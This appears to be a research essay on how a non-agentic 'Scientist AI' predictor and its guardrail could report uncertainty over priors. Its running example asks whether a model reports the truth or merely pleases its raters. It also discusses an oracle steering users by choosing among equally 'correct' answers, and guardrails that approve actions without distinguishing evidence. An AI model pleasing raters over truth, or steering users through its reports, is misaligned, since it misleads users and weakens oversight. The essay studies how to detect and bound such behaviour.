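This solves the earlier problem, in which the Bayesian learner missed the pattern that every second bit is 0. Suppose the market treats each pair of bits as one outcome and has 1,000 hypotheses, one of which specifies only this pattern. With δ = 0.01, the total error is at most 12.2. The probabilities that the market assigns to a 1 where the pattern requires a 0 therefore add up to less than 25, however long the sequence is.

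But the market also gives a single distribution, so if it forecasts the next unpatterned bit at 0.5, the forecast doesn't distinguish that bit from a fair coin toss. The guarantee also applies only to outcomes the learner sees under the actions it takes.

As a more informative by-product, Appel and Kosoy's decision algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses whose accumulated error is still within the bound. True hypotheses stay on the list with high probability. If H1 and H2 were the only two hypotheses, both would normally still be on it after 10,000 checkable items, which would correctly show that the two could not yet be told apart from the record. However, the list responds slowly to real evidence. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 6.0, and an audited item on which the model repeats the raters' mistake adds at most 0.56 to the error of H1. The algorithm would need at least 11 such items to remove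 H1, whereas three were enough to lower H1's probability from an even prior to 0.0001.

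## Reporting ignorance from a non-agentic predictor

LawZero, a research organisation where Yoshua Bengio works, is developing Scientist AI as a predictor with no goals of its own. In the 2026 design, every question has one correct answer, the posterior that follows from a single prior and a fixed dataset. Having only one correct answer is meant to make the system safer, so anyone who wants it to report a range of answers has to show that doing so preserves this safety benefit.

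### One prior, one posterior

The core of the design is the Predictor, a neural network that developers train towards the posterior Pₙ. They never reward it for what happens after people read its answers, because a system rewarded for the effects of its answers could learn to pursue those effects. The Scaffold, ordinary code outside the network, decides which answers to release.

A separate step sorts the data before training. Direct measurements, proofs and program outputs count as facts. Most other material is recorded as somebody's statement, and whether the statement is true becomes a hidden variable whose probability the Predictor estimates. In the rater example, the 10,000 answers would be recorded as the model's statements, and H1 (truth-reporting) and H2 (rater-pleasing) would be rival explanations of why the model made them. Sorting the data this way keeps the Predictor from treating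 every claim as a fact, but it does not make checkable answers informative about H1.

Bengio and colleagues say little about how to choose that prior. They want it to be "broad and epistemically neutral" and to give every causal model a positive probability, and they suggest favouring short descriptions. In the usual version, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's probability. If H2 takes five more bits to describe than H1, the prior odds are 32 to 1 in favour of H1, a probability of 0.97. But description length depends on the language used, and a language with a short expression for "what a rater would believe" could reverse the difference and give H1 a probability of 0.03.

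Where data can settle a question, the choice of language hardly matters. An audited item on which the raters are wrong changes the odds by a factor of 19, or about 4.2 bits (log₂ 19), so two such items outweigh the choice of language. When the data contain only checkable items, the choice of language determines the whole answer.

The design also relies on an argument from simplicity about what the Predictor's answers mean. When the Predictor gives a probability for "the camera was tampered with", the number should be the probability that this happened, not the probability that people would say it did. Bengio and colleagues argue that a single fact explains many reports more briefly than a separate account of each source would, and that a hidden second meaning would take longer to describe. They present this as an assumption for developers to test, and accept that they have only partly solved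 the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also assume realizability, on the grounds that language, mathematics and code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. However, a true model with a very long description would start with a tiny probability, and training might never find it. They compare the search for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, where there may always be a higher peak in unexplored country. They would supply all existing scientific theories as candidates so that the system at least does not overlook those.

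They also expect limited computing power to favour theories that take little computation to use, because the system will underestimate how well more demanding theories fit the data. This bias acts as a second, unstated prior, and varying P₀ would not reveal its influence.

None of this affects whether an answer is honest under Bengio and colleagues' definition, which concerns manipulation. A Predictor that reports 0.97 for H1 because its prior favors H1 by five bits is honest, and so is one that reports 0.03 because its prior disfavors H1 by five bits. The definition does not require either Predictor to add that the data contributed nothing to its answer.

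### Intervals and refusals in the 2026 design

Bengio and colleagues do allow for intervals. The statement "Pₙ(H1) lies between 0.9 and 1" is a mathematical claim whose truth depends on the prior and the data, so the Predictor can judge it. If the network estimates 0.97 with an error of at most 0.02, the posterior lies between 0.95 and 0.99. More computing power narrows this interval towards a single value, even if no evidence bears on H1. In the 2025 paper, they call this "computational uncertainty" because more computation can reduce it without more data.

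Their standard of caution is also relative to the posterior. For example, a cautious Predictor would rarely give a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9. If the prior alone puts the posterior at 0.97, an answer of 0.97 meets the standard. They also describe a classifier that answers "true" when the probability is near 1, "false" when it is near 0 and "unknown" in between. With a cut-off of 0.95, it would answer "unknown" about the next toss of a fair coin and "true" about H1.

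The system can also return no prediction. The network always produces a number, but the Scaffold withholds it if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least α, compared with giving no answer. Raising the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, whereas raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.41. With α = 0.5, the Scaffold would withhold an answer that caused the first increase and release one that caused the second.

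A missing answer therefore indicates danger rather than ignorance. Bengio and colleagues do recommend abstaining in safety-critical uses when the approximation error is large, but an accurately computed posterior for H1 has no such error, even if it is based on very little evidence.

### When several answers count as correct

Bengio and colleagues (2025) want the training objective to have a single best solution, which the network approaches with more computing power. They list this as one way to keep agency from emerging. If several answers satisfied the objective equally well, the data would not determine which one the network gave, and a capable system might choose the one whose effects it preferred.

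Suppose any reported probability of harm between 0.01 and 0.30 would count as correct, and a user will act if the reported probability is below 1/11, as in the earlier decision example. A system that could report either 0.01 or 0.30 would in effect decide whether the user acts, and neither report would count as an error.

Heitzig examines this problem when it arises from predictions that influence what they predict. In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Announcing 0.1 would discourage everyone enough to make 0.1 correct. Announcing 0.9 or 0.8 would also make that answer correct, although 0.8 is unstable. The oracle has no basis in the question for choosing among the three.

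One solution, which the 2025 paper suggests, is to ask what would happen if the answer had no effect on the world. Heitzig objects that the answer then describes a different world from the one its reader is in. In the 2026 design, the Predictor treats each released answer as an intervention, and the Scaffold chooses among self-consistent answers by audited criteria, such as a lower predicted probability of harm. Heitzig wants to remove this choice by having his oracle report a set determined by a rule fixed in advance.

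The set has to meet two conditions. Whatever part of it the readers adopt as their own view, the probability of success that results must lie in the set. And every number in the set must result from some part that they could adopt. One can build the smallest such set from below:

1. Estimate the probability of success if the oracle declines to answer. In the example, this is 0.4.
2. Estimate what would happen if the readers believed 0.4, and add the result to the set.
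3. Do the same for every part of the enlarged set, including any limits that the numbers approach, until nothing new appears.

Heitzig calls the result the least fixed point. Another round leaves it unchanged, and every other set with that property contains it. Enlarging the set never removes reactions, so the least fixed point always exists by a theorem of Knaster and Tarski.

The calculation is simpler if the oracle may report only intervals and people's reactions meet three conditions: a higher announcement never lowers the outcome, a small change in an announcement has a small effect, and the reaction to an interval stays within the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it. With Heitzig's formula for how people react to single numbers, announcing 0.40 leads to 0.31, announcing 0.31 leads to 0.23, announcing 0.23 leads to 0.17, and the sequence settles at 0.1. The oracle then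 reports "0.1 to 0.4".

This leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, because people who start from 0.4 never reach them. Heitzig also offers a rule that includes every self-fulfilling answer, which gives 0.1 to 0.9 in his example. The designers have to choose between the two rules, but after that the oracle has nothing left to select.

Heitzig's rule doesn't remove every route to influence. The set depends on estimates of what would happen after reports the oracle never makes, but an outcome is observed only for the report it does make. A network that systematically misjudged reactions to the other reports could still shift the set. Heitzig lists how to estimate these reactions among his open questions.

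Both 0.1 and 0.4 come from a single posterior and depend on the same prior, so the interval also doesn't reflect ignorance about priors. For H1, which no answer can affect, the oracle would still report one number.

### Would a class of priors meet the same objection?

Heitzig mentions sensitivity to the prior as a separate use for sets. A system that may report the posterior from any prior in the class can steer its users, just like the system that chose between 0.01 and 0.30. If it must instead report the lowest and highest posteriors, only one pair of numbers is correct. For a class of priors that gives H1 a probability between 0.03 and 0.97, and a record of checkable items, that pair is 0.03 and 0.97.

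No ordinary penalty scores sets properly, but developers could obtain this pair without scoring sets. They could write down twenty priors, make the choice of prior part of the query, and train the network towards the posterior under each. Ordinary code would then take the minimum and maximum of the network's twenty answers. Each of the twenty targets is unique, so the argument for a single best solution still applies. The 2026 paper's treatment of interval statements could also extend to this case, since "the posterior under the seventh prior is below 0.2" is a mathematical claim, just like the same statement about Pₙ. Bengio and colleagues do not propose this method.

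Twenty targets would take more computation than one, and approximation errors would widen the reported interval. If all twenty posteriors were 0.5 and the network's errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the lowest and highest answers would on average be about 0.075 apart. A user would mistake this gap for dependence on the prior. Developers could detect such errors by listing the same prior several times under different names.

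Fixing the class of priors in advance moves the discretion from the system to whoever writes the class. Bengio and colleagues already exclude from their guarantees any prior or dataset engineered so that the posterior steers events towards harm, and they would have to exclude a class of priors engineered that way too. Publishing the class before anyone asks a question would make such engineering harder. The class would also need an update rule that doesn't depend on payoffs, which rules out the infra-Bayesian update.

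However, a fixed class of priors does not solve Heitzig's problem. Investors who read "0.2 to 0.7" may react differently than they would to any single number in that interval. For questions of this kind, the system would also need a rule such as Heitzig's.

### A guardrail that uses the upper probability

The 2026 design uses the Predictor as a guardrail that estimates the harm an action or answer would cause. Heitzig suggests comparing the upper probability of harm with a threshold to decide whether to deploy, abstain or defer. In one version, the guardrail would allow an action if the upper probability is below the threshold, refuse it if the lower probability is above the threshold, and refer all other cases to a person.

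Suppose someone wants to use the model in the rater example as the vault's only guard. The probability of harm is 0.01 under H1 and 0.30 under H2, and the guardrail's threshold is 0.05. With a single prior of 0.97 for H1, the probability of harm is 0.019, so the guardrail allows the action even though the model has seen no evidence that distinguishes H1 from H2. The safety theorem in the 2026 paper would not reveal this fault, because Bengio and colleagues measure danger by the posterior itself. They say that whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards is a separate question. With a class of priors for H1 from 0.03 to 0.97, the lower probability of harm is 0.019 and the upper is 0.29, so the guardrail would refer the case to a person.

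In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and six co-authors instead start from one prior and look for cautious but plausible hypotheses to bound the probability of harm under the true hypothesis. One way to derive such a bound is to note that if the data come from a hypothesis with prior probability w, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δw. This holds because the expected value of 1/posterior never rises when the hypothesis is true, so the chance that 1/posterior ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. A guardrail can therefore keep every hypothesis whose posterior is at least δw and use the highest probability of harm among them as its bound.

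The table compares the three methods. Its last column uses an even prior (w = 0.5) and δ = 0.01, which gives a cut-off of 0.005.

| Evidence | Harm, even prior | Upper probability of harm, priors from 0.03 to 0.97 | Harm under the worst plausible hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 checkable items | 0.155 | 0.291 | 0.30 |
| The same and one true answer on an audited item | 0.025 | 0.192 | 0.30 |
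| The same and two true answers on audited items | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.01 |

After one audited item, only the guardrail with the even prior allows the action. After two, all three guardrails allow it. H2's probability has no effect on the bound from plausible hypotheses until it falls below the cut-off, when H2 is excluded from the calculation.

This bound also depends on the prior, because someone has to supply w. Covering a true hypothesis whose prior is one in a million would require a cut-off of 10⁻⁸, and dropping H2 would then take seven audited items instead of two. Both cautious methods also fail if the true hypothesis is missing from the list.

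How many safe actions the upper probability would block depends on the available evidence. In this example, the guardrail allows the action only if H2 has a probability below about 0.14 under every prior in the class, so the data must favour H1 by a factor of at least

6.25 × highest prior odds of H2.

For the five-bit class this is 200, which two audited items supply. Allowing a difference of ten bits raises it to 6,400, which requires three. When audits are possible, a much wider class therefore needs only one more audited item. When only checkable items are available, the guardrail never approves the action, even for a model that reports the truth.

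Refusing to answer is not always safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that refusing is the conservative option, and say that cases where it carries its own risk need separate analysis. If the guardrail is the vault's only protection, it should compare the risk of answering with the risk of refusing under each prior.

The guardrail should compare the log-odds of harm with and without an answer under each prior separately, not compare the ends of two intervals. Suppose one prior puts the probability of harm at 0.010 if the Scaffold stays silent and 0.011 if it answers, and another puts it at 0.20 and 0.21. Answering adds 0.10 to the log-odds under the first prior and 0.06 under the second. But subtracting the lowest log-odds for silence from the highest for an answer gives 3.3, and a guardrail that did this would refuse almost everything.

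### Claims that may lack a truth value

Whether the model would report a tampered camera is an empirical question, and suitable tests could narrow the interval for it. But philosophers disagree about whether moral claims, such as "It is wrong to use a model that tells people what they want to hear", can be true or false. The 2026 design avoids taking a side by recording only that a particular person made the claim. The Predictor could then estimate how many people would agree with it, and a survey could narrow that estimate. Bengio and colleagues add that they cannot guarantee that the system will converge on the moral truth if moral claims do have truth values.

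Replacing one probability with a set doesn't help when a claim may have no truth value. Every distribution in a credal set gives the claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, so even the widest interval, 0 to 1, implies that the claim is either true or false and that the evidence doesn't settle which. If the claim has no truth value, that implication is wrong, however cautious the interval looks. One could add "neither" as a third outcome, but it is hard to see what observation would bear on its probability, so the prior would determine that too.

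Sorting claims into those that are true or false and those that express preferences also requires a judgement that data cannot supply. When the system explains a recorded claim, Bengio and colleagues require it to treat the claim's truth as a hidden variable. But they treat "Red is the best color" as an expression of preference that is neither true nor false. Somebody has to decide whether "torture is wrong" is true or false or expresses a preference.

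A guardrail's designers specify what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues call this a normative decision, while the probability of the specified harm is an empirical matter. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.02 if only theft of the diamond counts, and 0.15 if undetected tampering counts too. Reporting "0.02 to 0.15" would suggest that more data could narrow the range. Reporting both numbers with their definitions would be clearer, because the user needs to choose a definition.

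### Are the underlying probabilities coherent?

An interval over priors is only as good as the probabilities used to calculate it. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven current language models obey the law of total probability, under which the probability of an event must equal its average over the possible cases. In one item, sources with different track records disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The correct probabilities are 0.258 that a certain newspaper is careful, 0.114 that the plant will close if it is, and 0.374 that the plant will close if it isn't, so

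0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

must also be the probability of closure. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the value calculated from its other answers.

The average gap, in log-odds, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. For the first two models, this is less than two percentage points. Some of the gaps were just instability and changed when Potash reworded the question. In four models, part of the gap persisted across wordings, at 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and between 0.27 and 0.35 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 83 comparisons per model.

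A log-odds gap of 0.35 would turn a probability of harm of 0.04 into 0.056. With a threshold of 0.05, the guardrail's decision could then depend on whether it queried the model about harm directly or case by case. The same gap turns 0.50 into 0.59, so we could learn nothing about the prior from such a model's interval of 0.48 to 0.55. Potash also found that the persistent gaps varied mostly from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them.

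None of these models is a Scientist AI, whose training objective penalises inconsistent answers, so the test does not show how well that design would do. Bengio and colleagues expect the network's immediate answers to be "potentially incoherent" and would improve them by averaging over possible explanations. In Potash's test, averaging over cases gave an answer closer to the truth in only 39 to 49 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, so current models would gain little from such averaging.

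The gap is still worth publishing because larger gaps went with larger errors within every model, and one can measure the gap without knowing the truth. But passing the test, like satisfying Walley's coherence, does not show that the prior is reasonable.

### A sample report

Suppose someone asks a Scientist AI whether the model in the rater example reports the truth, after 10,000 checkable items and no audits. With a class of priors fixed in advance, the system could report the following:

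| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model report the truth (H1) or what its raters would believe (H2)? |
| Probability of H1 | 0.03 to 0.97 |
| Class of priors | All priors under which the descriptions of H1 and H2 differ by at most five bits, in either direction; published before the question |
| Interval before the data | 0.03 to 0.97 |
| Likelihood ratio of the data | 1, so the data do not favour either hypothesis |
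| Computational error | At most 0.01 at either end |
| What would narrow the interval | Audited items on which the raters are wrong |
| After one such item, if the model repeats the raters' mistake | 0.002 to 0.63 |
| After three such items, if it repeats the mistake each time | 0.000005 to 0.005 |
| After three such items, if it gives the true answer each time | 0.995 to 0.999995 |
| What would not narrow it | More items that the raters judge correctly |
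| Assumptions | The model follows one of the two rules and slips on one item in twenty |
| Rival not included | H3, under which the model reports what the auditors would conclude |

Readers who reject the five-bit limit can apply the likelihood ratio to their own prior, which it leaves unchanged here. The last row matters most if the audits favour H1, because the audits cannot distinguish H1 from H3.
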